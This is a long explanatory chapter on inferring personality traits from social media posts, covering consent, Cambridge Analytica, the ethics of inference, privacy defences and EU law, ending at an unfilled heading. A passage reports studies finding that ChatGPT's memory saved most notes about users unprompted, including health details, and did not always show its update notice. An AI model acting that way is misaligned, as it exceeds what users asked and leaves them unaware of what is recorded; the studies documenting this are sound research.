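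Health messages are tailored in the hope that people will follow advice that suits them. Matz and colleagues suggest that highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression could receive ads for professional help or self-help material, and they cite studies in which psychologically tailored health messages changed the behaviour of patients and at-risk groups. Language models have not yet been shown to do this reliably. In the 2024 experiments, ChatGPT wrote appeals to exercise more, aimed either at people who pursue gains or at people who try to avoid losses. The matching effect was small (.12) and not statistically significant.

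Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, had 90 people evaluate messages of the kind a health app might send, some of them written to suit a Big Five profile. Whether a particular message was personalised mattered less than how many personalised messages someone had seen overall. A health app may therefore benefit more from a consistently suitable tone than from a single well-matched reminder. The study did not test whether the messages led anyone to exercise.

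People also like to learn about themselves. Millions voluntarily took the myPersonality tests, and someone who asks software to score their own posts can compare the result with what they already know. But requesting a score doesn't make it more accurate, and a person who believes a wrong score may start to see themselves differently.

Knowing one's own traits may offer some protection against targeted ads. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, participants answered eight questions about extraversion and then saw how many of 100 random people were more or less extraverted than they were. Simchon and colleagues cite evidence that giving people such information helps them spot messages aimed at their personality. They also propose software that compares a user's traits with the wording of each ad and alerts the user when the match looks suspiciously good. The software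 would need the user's trait scores, which a short questionnaire could supply more accurately than the user's posts.

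## What did the people whose posts were analysed agree to?

People who fill in a personality questionnaire know that somebody will score their answers, whereas those whose posts are scored may have joined a research project, accepted an app's terms without reading them, or never heard of the scoring software. The volunteers whose data trains a model have normally agreed to something, but the model's owner can then use it to score other people without asking them.

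### myPersonality: volunteers for research

In 2007 David Stillwell put a personality questionnaire on Facebook for about 50 friends. Friends of friends joined in, and Michal Kosinski joined the project in 2009. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) report in *myPersonality Project website* that six million people had taken one of the project's questionnaires by the time they closed the application in 2012.

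New users first agreed that researchers could use their test scores anonymously. They could separately choose to share their Facebook data by accepting a consent statement and then confirming in a window that Facebook displayed. About 40% did. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never recorded data about the volunteers' friends. However, the volunteers' own posts contain information about people who did not consent, such as a sister whose divorce is mentioned in a status update.

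If forty per cent of six million people shared their data, the total is 2.4 million. New Scientist put it at roughly three million in 2018. A Facebook spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the company's best estimate was four million, but this counted everyone who had installed the application, whether or not they had shared a profile.

The volunteers had agreed to research, but they could hardly foresee what researchers would learn to infer. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) pointed out that someone may be happy to share their gender and political leanings without realising that a photo could reveal something about their health or sexual orientation. Stillwell and Kosinski had given a similar warning in 2013, a year after the application closed, when they showed that software could predict intimate traits from people's Likes without their noticing.

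### Where the myPersonality data went

Stillwell and Kosinski gave other academics anonymised data for non-commercial research. According to SC Magazine's summary of a New Scientist investigation, more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions registered for access, including researchers at Facebook and Google. One professor put the login details in a public file for students on GitHub, a code-sharing site. For four years, anyone who found the file could access the data of more than three million people. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they closed the account once they learned of this in April 2018, and that it was the only such breach in nine years. Anonymising data removes names, but details in a status update, such as a workplace or a wedding date, can still identify its author.

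They also say they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose. Gizmodo found that the project's page advertised commercial uses of the database, such as personalising Hilton's apps and recommending jobs. Both can be true if the companies received a model's predictions but never saw the data behind it. In that case, someone who volunteered for academic research may have helped to train a commercial product. Stillwell also earned money from the application through advertisements and a premium charge, according to a conflict-of-interest statement by Matz and colleagues.

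Facebook suspended myPersonality in spring 2018 and banned it that August. In *An Update on Our App Investigation* (Archibong, 2018), a Facebook vice-president said that the app was banned because its owners had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook had no evidence that they had taken data about users' friends. Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical", since nobody had used the app since 2012. BBC News' *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* (2018) also quotes Stillwell's objection that Facebook had known about the research for years. In 2011, the company had invited Stillwell to a workshop on using Facebook data, and its researchers were among those who registered for the dataset.

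Volunteers who changed their minds could delete their data through the application until 2017. After that, Stillwell told Gizmodo, deletion was no longer possible, as is normal for anonymised research data. The two founders stopped sharing the full dataset in 2018, but Gjurković and colleagues note that researchers kept using the small public subset. Di Cursi and colleagues later fed posts from that subset to GPT-4, as Peters and Matz had done with posts from the larger dataset. The volunteers had agreed to research, and this was still research, but those who consented in 2009 could not have expected researchers to process their status updates with a commercial language model.

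### Cambridge Analytica: the friends nobody asked

Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL, a British group that wanted personality profiles of American voters. In early 2014 SCL representatives approached psychologists at the University of Cambridge, including the lecturer Aleksandr Kogan. Stillwell and Kosinski say they turned down Kogan's request to use the myPersonality data for SCL. But according to Gizmodo, Kogan wrote in an email that Stillwell refused to hand over the data because the users had volunteered for academic research, yet the pair still planned to supply personality predictions until a disagreement over money.

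Kogan instead collected new data with an application from an earlier academic project. Facebook had just barred new applications from collecting data about users' friends, but existing ones could continue for another year. Kogan told the US Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that a new company, Global Science Research (GSR), renamed the application and deleted the references to academic use from its terms. Users had to follow a link on the login page to read the new terms, *THISISYOURDIGITALLIFE APP APPLICATION END USER TERMS AND CONDITIONS*, under which GSR might collect the Likes "of your profile and of your network" and sell the data.

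In the summer of 2014, a survey company recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars. According to *Opinion of the Commission*, which Phillips wrote for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), half of the participants at first refused to let an application collect their Facebook data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a message promising that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The application still collected each participant's Facebook user ID, which leads to that person's profile. The FTC treated these facts as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint.

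The refusals are some of the best evidence of what people want. These participants had already signed up for a paid survey, and half still refused when asked for their Facebook data. The others may have agreed without reading the terms, and those who agreed after the new message relied on a false assurance.

Their friends had no chance to refuse. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the application, which collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends, around 200 for each participant. Kogan points out that it could reach only friends whose privacy settings allowed this, but leaving a setting unchanged is not the same as agreeing to a personality assessment. Kogan also told senators that blanket terms like Facebook's "run counter to true informed consent", and GSR's terms were just as broad.

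Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, put the number of users worldwide at about 300,000 and cited Facebook's estimate that the application collected data on up to 87 million people (ICO, 2020). At least a million of them were in the UK, where Facebook counted fewer than 2,000 users.

Kogan trained a model on the participants' Likes and survey answers, then used it to score their friends from Likes alone, so the personality scores did not come from posts. GSR's terms also covered status updates, but neither Phillips nor Kogan lists them among the data collected.

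### What the company said and what investigators found

Kogan passed about 30 million profiles to SCL. The table compares four of the company's statements with the British regulator's findings. The first comes from marketing material and the second from a certificate the company gave Facebook. Verdict reported the other two, which a spokesman made at a 2018 press conference.

| What the company said | What the regulator found |
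|---|---|
| It had over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults | This may have been an exaggeration; the Facebook Likes, for instance, covered 30 million people |
| By April 2017 it had deleted all the Facebook data from Kogan's application | Staff had deleted data but were unsure how well the deletion had worked |
| Kogan's data was "virtually useless" | The company merged the data with its voter database and used it to calculate further scores |
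| It pitched for work with the Brexit campaign Leave.EU but did not get it | It appeared to have done a little work for Leave.EU, using a party's membership data and not Facebook data |

It is less clear whether the profiles influenced anyone's advertising. The ICO found that the company used the combined data to identify groups of similar voters for campaigns to target. It suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine from the digital evidence which data, if any, was used in a specific part of a campaign. It ruled out any use in the Brexit referendum, because the profiles Kogan supplied covered only American voters.

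The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's internal communications, which the British authorities had seized. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham said the Senate committee had never asked her office for them.

The Outline reported an email in which Kogan put the correlation between his model's predicted scores and actual scores at about .3 for every trait, which is close to the average for published models. Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role* reports Kogan's testimony that the model got all five traits right for 1% of users and all five wrong for about 6%.

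A correlation of .3 can produce those percentages, bad as they sound. Suppose the model places each person in the low, middle or high third on every trait. At r = .3, it picks the correct third about 42% of the time. If the traits are unrelated, it gets all five right for .42⁵ of people, or 1.3%, and all five wrong for .58⁵, or 6.6%. Random guessing would give 0.4% and 13%.

Kogan also told British MPs that the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average. This fits a correlation of .3 as well. If predicted scores vary as widely as real ones, their typical error in standard deviations is

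√(2 − 2r) = √1.4 = 1.18

Assuming that everyone is average gives an error of 1, and picking scores at random gives 1.41. Shrinking the predictions towards the average would have reduced the error to .95, a slight improvement on having no data.

The company had reasons to talk up the profiles when it was selling them, and by 2018 both it and Kogan had reasons to play them down. The internal messages that the ICO read are better evidence. In them, staff doubted the work's accuracy and reliability, and some worried about their leaders' public claims. The regulator added that the models probably did much worse on people whose data had not been used to train them. That group included the friends, who made up nearly all of the people scored.

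### PANDORA: public comments and no consent form

Gjurković and colleagues did not ask the 10,288 Reddit users in PANDORA for permission. They relied on an exemption in the ethics code for psychological research. The exemption lets researchers study existing records without informed consent if they protect confidentiality and if disclosure would not expose people to legal liability or harm their finances, job prospects or reputation. They also noted that Reddit users accept that their comments are public and that other services can retrieve them. They removed content at users' request and promised to keep doing so. An academic ethics board approved the study.

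Most Reddit users write under pseudonyms, and the people with Big Five scores had published those scores themselves. But someone who posts a test result in a discussion of that test has not agreed to let researchers combine it with years of their other comments and any age, gender or location they mentioned. The removal procedure helps only people who know that the dataset exists.

The condition about job prospects is also harder to meet than it looks. Employers already buy personality scores, and anyone who searches for the exact wording of a comment may find the account that posted it. If that account shows the author's name, a recruiter could see that person's low conscientiousness score.

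Users' expectations also matter, because a public post can be visible to anyone without being available for every purpose. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought that researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. The survey covered research in general, not software that infers traits such as neuroticism, but it gives little support to the idea that people who post in public have agreed to be studied.

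Researchers can ask for consent, at least in smaller studies. For *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni studied Italian Facebook users who gave informed consent in 2018 and granted access to their posts through Facebook's login. A university ethics board also approved the study. Asking for consent meant a much smaller and less varied sample, which the team recruited through participants' own contacts.

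The researchers later sent the posts to Google's and OpenAI's models through the companies' official interfaces. Neither model existed in 2018, so the participants cannot have agreed to their use specifically. A general agreement to research may cover this, depending on the wording of the consent form and what the companies do with the text.

### From public posts to private chats

People now tell chatbots things they would never post. ChatGPT's *memory* feature saves notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these notes. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had used their legal right to obtain their data from OpenAI and then donated it to the researchers. Fifteen of them had no saved memories.

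The donors agreed to the study, but they had seldom asked ChatGPT to save the notes. The researchers searched the message before each note for expressions such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request for only 84 notes, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search can miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of requested notes may be a little higher.

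A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found almost the same share. It analysed 7,051 notes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found no command behind 95% of them, even though its search also allowed for typing errors and several languages.

Dash and colleagues classified 52% of the notes as containing psychological information. One of these notes records that a user fears failure, especially when making major career decisions. Of the psychological notes, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, such as wanting to learn Spanish, while 14% recorded emotions and 11% beliefs. The researchers did not look for Big Five scores, although readers could easily think they did from the headline of a press report on the study, *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

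Most notes also stayed close to what people had written. GPT-4o compared each note with the user's history and rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". This is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else.

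Users who read OpenAI's documentation are warned that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and that they can review or delete these notes or switch memory off. The documentation also says that the system should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the notes of 35% of participants. This figure is less certain than the one for psychological information, because GPT-4o, which did the sorting, agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data, compared with 93% on psychological categories.

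Many users probably never read the documentation. Zaman and Hoque cite earlier research in which most people assumed that whatever they disclosed stayed within one chat. When the two researchers tried ChatGPT's memory feature, the "memory updated" notice did not appear every time it saved something. It also recorded passing complaints as lasting facts, such as a cough as a persistent condition. A personality estimate based on such notes could reflect a bad week rather than a lasting trait. Both studies describe an older version of memory. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that builds a picture of a user from many conversations.

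Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and offers the user a less personal wording before they send it. For instance, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user.

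## When is it wrong to infer someone's traits without asking?

Most people whose posts have been scored by software never agreed to it. That alone does not make the scoring wrong, because people judge each other's characters every day without asking, and hardly anyone objects. The moral question is what, if anything, changes when they use software to do it.

### The case for not asking

People who post in public have chosen to let strangers read their posts, and strangers draw conclusions from what they read. They do this offline too: Peters and Matz cite studies in which people predicted strangers' traits from their offices, bedrooms or taste in music. Nobody needs permission to think that a colleague with a colour-coded bookshelf is probably conscientious. If a person may read 200 public posts and conclude that the writer is anxious, it isn't obvious why software may not do the same.

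The case for inferring traits without asking is stronger in research, because the findings can benefit many people and asking every author is often impractical when many accounts are abandoned or pseudonymous. Asking also changes the sample. If anxious people refuse more often than calm ones, a study of those who agreed will underestimate anxiety, and advice based on it may suit the refusers badly. Someone whose posts make up a ten-thousandth of an average also seems to lose very little.

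These arguments show that inferring traits without consent is sometimes acceptable, but they depend on the assumptions that software is much like a human reader and that the person is not harmed. Most of the objections challenge one of these assumptions.

### Information that nobody disclosed

A woman posts about recipes and late trains for five years without mentioning how she feels, and software gives her a high score for neuroticism. She disclosed what she posted, but the score is new information, and she had no say in whether it was created. *Hiding opinions from machine learning* likewise notes that companies can infer private information that was never part of a person's digital trace.

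Models can use Facebook Likes to infer traits that users haven't disclosed. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which fewer than 5% of the users a model classified as gay had liked a page explicitly about being gay, so the model based nearly all of these classifications on other Likes.

A defender can reply that nobody owns the conclusions other people draw from public posts by sound reasoning. This reply works well when the writer could have foreseen the conclusion, as when readers infer that someone who posts about a party every weekend is outgoing. It works much less well for inferences from statistical patterns across thousands of people, because writers can't hold back clues they don't know they are giving. The objection to inferring traits without asking is therefore stronger for neuroticism,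 which people can often keep to themselves, than for extraversion, which is obvious to anyone who meets them.

### Public posts in a different setting

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, each setting has its own norms about who may pass what information to whom. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, she argues, even if the information isn't secret. Patients tell doctors about their drinking, for example, but do not expect the doctor to tell their employer. Nissenbaum describes every flow by the five features in the table, which compares an invented post with a score based on it.

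| Feature | The post | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | A new mother | The same woman |
| Who sends it | She does | A software company |
| Who receives it | Other parents on a forum | A recruiter |
| Kind of information | She cried over a dropped spoon | High neuroticism |
| Terms | Parents swap sympathy and advice | The company sells it without telling her |

Only the first row stays the same, so the fact that anyone could have read the forum doesn't settle the matter.

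Michael Zimmer made a related point in his 2010 paper *"But the data is already public"*. Researchers had released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students at an American college, without their names. Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard using only the published descriptions of the data. The research assistants who collected the profiles belonged to Harvard's Facebook network, so they may have seen pages that students had made visible to other members but not to the public.

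Contextual integrity is hard to apply online mainly because norms there are vague and keep changing. A rule against every unexpected use of a public post would also block work by historians and journalists. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values, including the purposes of the setting, better than the old one. A study of how new parents cope might pass that test on the parenting forum, but a recruiter's personality scores would not, because they would lead parents to stop asking for help.

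### Scale, secrecy and the chance to object

Software can score a million people's personalities, and a company can store the scores, sell them and combine them with other records, whereas a person who reads a stranger's posts out of curiosity may soon forget most of them. If one recruiter misses a joke in an applicant's post, the next may get it, but if 50 employers buy the same software, it may misread that applicant 50 times.

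Scoring applicants at scale with software also makes prejudice easier to check for. An auditor can run the same résumé through a program twice and compare the scores, which is much harder to do with a recruiter. A company could therefore argue that its software is fairer than the people it replaces, but only if it discloses the scoring, because outsiders cannot test software they do not know about.

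Secrecy also prevents people from objecting. Goethals and colleagues consider inferences especially intrusive when people neither know about them nor can contest them. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan because of an inference has a reason to ask what it was based on, though it is fair that people can't contest a stranger's opinion of them if it stays private.

A trait score is harder to contest than a wrong address. If software rates someone as disagreeable, they cannot produce a document that proves otherwise, and an angry complaint may seem to confirm the score. A right to have the decision made again without the score would be more useful than a right to contest the score.

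### When does knowing someone's traits become manipulation?

*Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* warns that people can use knowledge of someone's personality and emotional state to manipulate that person's behaviour. For instance, a lender who knows from a customer's scores that they worry a lot could write to them about everything that might go wrong without a loan.

All persuasion involves adapting to an audience. A good teacher reassures an anxious pupil and challenges a confident one, and few people would call that manipulation. Whether tailoring a message is manipulative depends on whether it helps people decide or exploits a weakness, and on whether it would still work if they knew why they were seeing it. The measured effects of matching messages to personality are mostly small, so fears of mass mind control are exaggerated, but trying to exploit someone's weakness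 is wrong even when it has little effect.

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* reports that the public clearly opposes the use of personal data and sensitive information to personalise political messages, and that only 25% of people worldwide trust social media to handle their data responsibly. Such opposition in a survey undermines the claim that people who post in public have accepted these uses, though it doesn't prove that the uses are wrong. The paper suggests limiting the inferences algorithms can make as well as the data companies collect.

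### Are accurate scores worse than inaccurate ones?

Critics of personality inference complain both that it reveals too much about people and that it gets them wrong. It can seem that no evidence could answer both complaints, because poor scores would answer only the first, by revealing little, and good scores would answer only the second, by describing people correctly.

Loss of privacy and false labels mostly affect different people. Suppose a model as accurate as Park and colleagues' (.38) places 100 people in the most neurotic quarter. About 42 of them belong there and have lost some privacy, while the other 58 are mislabeled. A model as accurate as a second questionnaire would mislabel fewer people, about 36, but would expose more, about 64.

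Labels for extreme scores are even less reliable. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues used Likes to pick out the 10% of Facebook users with the highest predicted extraversion. About 3% of all users had the maximum score on the questionnaire, and the published averages imply that only about 8% of the selected users did. That is more than twice the rate expected by chance, but more than nine in ten of the selected users still did not have the maximum score, although many of them were presumably fairly outgoing.

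The same inference can invade a person's privacy and lead to unfair treatment. For example, a correct score for high neuroticism exposes something private, and if an employer uses it to reject the person for a job that an anxious person could do well, the employer also treats them unfairly.

Low accuracy somewhat weakens the privacy objection, because a company with such uncertain scores knows far less about its users than its marketing might suggest.

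But much of the objection to inferring traits without asking still holds when the inferences are inaccurate. A man who peers through a neighbour's frosted window wrongs her even if he sees only shapes. People who buy personality scores also tend to treat them as knowledge, so a score, like a rumour, can damage someone whether or not it is true. An objection based only on today's accuracy would need revising with every better model, while the complaints about secrecy and setting would not.

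### Does staying silent work?

Continuing to post might count as a kind of acceptance if people could easily avoid being scored. The simplest way to refuse is to stop posting, but someone who stops may still be scored from what other people post.

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated how well an ideal program could predict the next word in someone's tweets. They analysed the tweets of 927 users and of the 15 people each user mentioned most. Extrapolating to many more contacts, they estimated that the program could predict up to 61% of a user's words from the contacts' tweets alone, and up to 64% with the user's own tweets as well. They concluded that about 95% of the achievable accuracy requires no data from the user.

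That figure is easy to misread because the program could guess 51% of words even from tweets by unrelated people, since so much of English is predictable. A user's own circle adds 13 percentage points to this, and the contacts supply nearly 10 of them, or about three quarters. That is still a large share, but the study measured an upper limit on guessing words and did not test personality.

In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) tested one trait by predicting whether Twitter users were introverts or extraverts from at least 100 tweets that other people had sent them. They checked the predictions against the Myers-Briggs types the users had posted. The predictions were right for 67.3% of users, compared with 65.3% when based on the users' own tweets and 64.8% for calling everyone an introvert. For gender, predictions from incoming tweets were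 right 79.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for always guessing the more common gender. Friends' tweets can easily reveal someone's gender, through words like "bro" or "you ladies", but in this study they revealed very little about extraversion.

Even people who never join a platform may have private information inferred from its users' data. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) used old data from a defunct social network and found that its users' personal data and contact lists could predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who were not on it. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contacts. Garcia did not test personality. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia cautions that the findings do not show that platforms build profiles of non-users.

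People who read without posting also leave data that can be used to infer their traits. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting* describes a model that predicts Reddit users' personalities from the text they have read.

There is little evidence that a person's friends on social media reveal that person's Big Five traits. When friends do reveal something, the person cannot prevent it by not posting.

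### Rewriting posts to hide the clues

People who want to keep posting can try to remove the clues first, but deleting names and places is not enough. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The post names no place, but the shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably in that city.

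One anonymization method uses a language model to guess a writer's personal details and explain its reasoning. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those details, and the first model then guesses again. Researchers tested the method on comments from 426 Reddit users, which human readers had labeled for eight attributes, such as age, location and income. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labels correctly from the original comments and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. A commercial tool that blanks out identifying words reduced accuracy only to 66.3%.

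Specific facts were much easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46.1%. Staab and colleagues did not test personality, but it may be hard to hide, as country was, because its signs are weak and scattered across hundreds of posts.

Ordinary polishing also hides some attributes better than others. In the essay experiments by Sourati and colleagues, the classifiers lost about 85% of their advantage over chance for age group, but only 36% for gender and a similar share for personality. Rewriting also made them more likely to label Republicans as Democrats. Software can therefore infer a false profile from a rewritten post, which protects the writer's privacy but may still get them treated unfairly.

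Paraphrasing also protects some writers more than others. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether it could stop software from recognising an author. After GPT-4 paraphrased the texts, the software's score stayed at .90 for one writer but fell from .91 to .72 for another.

A newer approach is to try to make the language model refuse to guess. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote posts and added a specially chosen string of text to the end. On open models, this cut the accuracy of guesses about attributes such as age and location from around 50% to below 5%. They did not test personality either, and a profiler who noticed the string could presumably delete it.

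### Hiding data from the model

*Cloaking* hides selected items of a person's data from prediction software but leaves them visible to friends. Chen and colleagues tested it on all five traits, using the Likes of American myPersonality volunteers. For each user in the 10% with the highest predicted scores on a trait, they removed Likes one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the user dropped out of that group. The table shows the average number of Likes removed, for users with about 218 Likes each.

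| Trait | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.7 | 37.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.7 | 24.5 |
| Extraversion | 4.4 | 58.0 |
| Agreeableness | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Neuroticism | 9.1 | 125.2 |

With logistic regression, people had to hide only a few Likes to drop out of the top 10%. Naive Bayes, a slightly less accurate method, treats every Like as separate evidence, so ten Likes for similar bands count ten times. A company could therefore make cloaking much harder by switching to naive Bayes. Dropping out of the top 10% is also a modest goal, because someone just below the cut-off still has a high score.

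Cloaking also becomes less effective as users add new Likes. Goethals and colleagues give the example of John, a user with 88 Likes whom a model classified as a Republican. Hiding two of them, "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", changed the classification, but by the time he had 175 Likes, the model classified him as a Republican again. Among users whom a model had classified as male, hiding individual Likes still worked for only 21.5% once their Likes had doubled, compared with 86.6% when every Like on the same topics was hidden, including new ones.

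The researchers simulated the passing of time by removing a random half of each person's Likes and gradually putting them back, so real changes in taste could produce different results. They tested hiding gender, politics or sexual orientation, but not personality, and the effect on the accuracy of personality predictions was mostly small. Someone who hides their politics this way can therefore expect their Big Five scores to remain about as predictable.

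Cloaking also needs the company's cooperation, because users cannot see which Likes influence its model. These experiments used Likes, so they do not show how many posts someone would have to hide.

Di Cursi and colleagues suggest giving people full control by letting them run the software on their own computers, without sending their data to anyone. Ding and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of about 2.4 million Instagram messages, which adolescents donated with consent. The researchers ran all the models themselves, so no outside AI company received the text. Local analysis protects only people who choose it, and strangers can still analyse their public posts.

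None of these methods gives people a dependable way to refuse, so treating continued posting as consent would be a mistake. The methods also leave refusing up to the person being scored, who may not know there is anything to refuse.

### Three cases

Suppose researchers want to know whether people in towns with long commutes write more anxiously. They score a million public posts by town and publish only the averages. Most of the objections are much weaker here, because nobody receives or acts on an individual's score. *Social capital I*, a study based on Facebook data, shows how group-level research can protect people's privacy. Its researchers used a script that removed personal identifiers, produced group results and then deleted the raw data it had generated. They also added random noise to the published figures, and a university ethics board approved the project.

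With such safeguards, the commuting study seems permissible without asking everyone. It should still exclude forums where people seek help in a crisis, unless the research serves those people. It should also exclude very small towns, where an average may describe a handful of residents. The researchers should consider who might use the results, since an insurer could charge higher premiums to everyone in an "anxious" town.

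A self-discovery app is easier to defend. The user asks for the score, knows that it exists and can ignore it. If the app runs on the user's phone and deletes the posts afterwards, the information stays in the setting where the user put it. The developer's main duty is to be honest about error. If the app's scores correlate with self-reports at .38, it can accurately tell someone who scores one standard deviation above average, "Your posts suggest above-average extraversion, but about one person in three with this result would rate themselves below average." Telling them "You are an extravert" would overstate the result. The app becomes harder to justify if the developer sells the scores, or if users upload private chats to find out what a partner or flatmate is like, because users can't consent for other people.

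An employer who secretly infers applicants' traits from their posts is open to several objections. The applicants wrote the posts for friends and disclosed no trait scores, and they could lose a job because of an error they cannot correct. In an interview, applicants at least know they are being judged and can explain a clumsy answer, even though interviewers often judge character badly. Employers may prefer inferred scores because applicants can fake a questionnaire, but the likely benefit is tiny because the scores probably predict job performance so poorly.

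Telling applicants about the scoring would remove the secrecy but not the other problems. Applicants who need the job can hardly refuse, and if some do, an employer may wonder what they are hiding. Greater accuracy would not make the practice acceptable either. Employers would reject fewer people by mistake, but they would also learn more about the private character of every applicant, including those they never hire.

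## What does the law allow?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on inferring personality from posts. In the EU, anyone who scores identifiable people needs a legal justification and normally has to tell them about it. In the US, the rules depend much more on the state, what the score is for and whether the company lied about it.

### Inferred traits under European data-protection law

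The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An inferred personality score fits that definition even if it is wrong. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant seeking access to his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. A score attached to a pseudonym is also personal data if someone could reasonably work out who is behind it.

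Scoring someone's personality from their posts is *profiling* under Article 4(4) of the GDPR. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* breaks the definition into three criteria: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it evaluates personal aspects of someone. Big Five scoring meets all three. Article 4(4) does not mention personality, but its examples include reliability, behaviour and performance at work.

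Profiling needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor fit for scraped posts because it must be specific and informed, and people who post in public have not agreed to a personality assessment. That usually leaves *legitimate interests*, which a company can rely on if its interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. That weighing includes what the person could reasonably expect, so a recruiter who reads an applicant's LinkedIn page has a stronger case than one who scores ten years of the applicant's posts about football.

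Regulators disagree about how broadly this basis applies. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that scraping by companies and private individuals is almost always illegal, partly because it did not accept a purely commercial interest as legitimate. Later that year, in a case about a tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can be legitimate, provided that the processing is strictly necessary. The ruling helps companies meet the first part of the test but not the other two.

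A company that collects posts from a platform must also tell the people who wrote them within a month, and say where the data came from. Researchers can skip individual messages if these would take disproportionate effort, but they still have to protect people's interests, for instance by publishing a notice. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so someone who pastes a friend's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity is probably exempt, but a landlord who does the same with a prospective tenant's posts is not.

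### When a score gives away something more sensitive

Article 9 forbids processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* quotes the list, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Personality is not on the list, so a neuroticism score gets less protection than data in these categories.

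A trait score may still reveal something on the list. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded organisations, among others, to declare their interests, including the name of any spouse, cohabitee or partner. An ethics commission published the declarations online. The commission sanctioned a person who had not filed a declaration, and that person challenged the law.

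A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but it often reveals the partner's sex, from which readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories* reports that national authorities had disagreed about whether Article 9 covers such deductions. In August 2022 the Court of Justice decided that it does. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* adds that it is unclear where to draw the line.

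That uncertainty matters for trait scores. A company that turns high neuroticism into a "depression risk" label is processing health data. A bare neuroticism score is harder to classify, because plenty of healthy people worry a lot. Openness is related to liberal politics, but the openness scores from Park and colleagues' model would pick the more liberal of two people only about 57% of the time. Those scores are much weaker evidence of political views than a partner's name is of sexual orientation.

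Two later judgments suggest that a company cannot avoid Article 9 just because its scores are unreliable. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. None of these cases concerned a personality score. The court will eventually need some threshold, because almost everything people write is weakly correlated with their politics or health.

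The posts can be a bigger problem than the score, since a few years of anyone's updates will probably mention an illness, a church or an election. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which may cover an openly published post about a diagnosis. The exception seems very unlikely to cover a diagnosis that software has inferred from posts about something else.

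### Seeing and contesting a score

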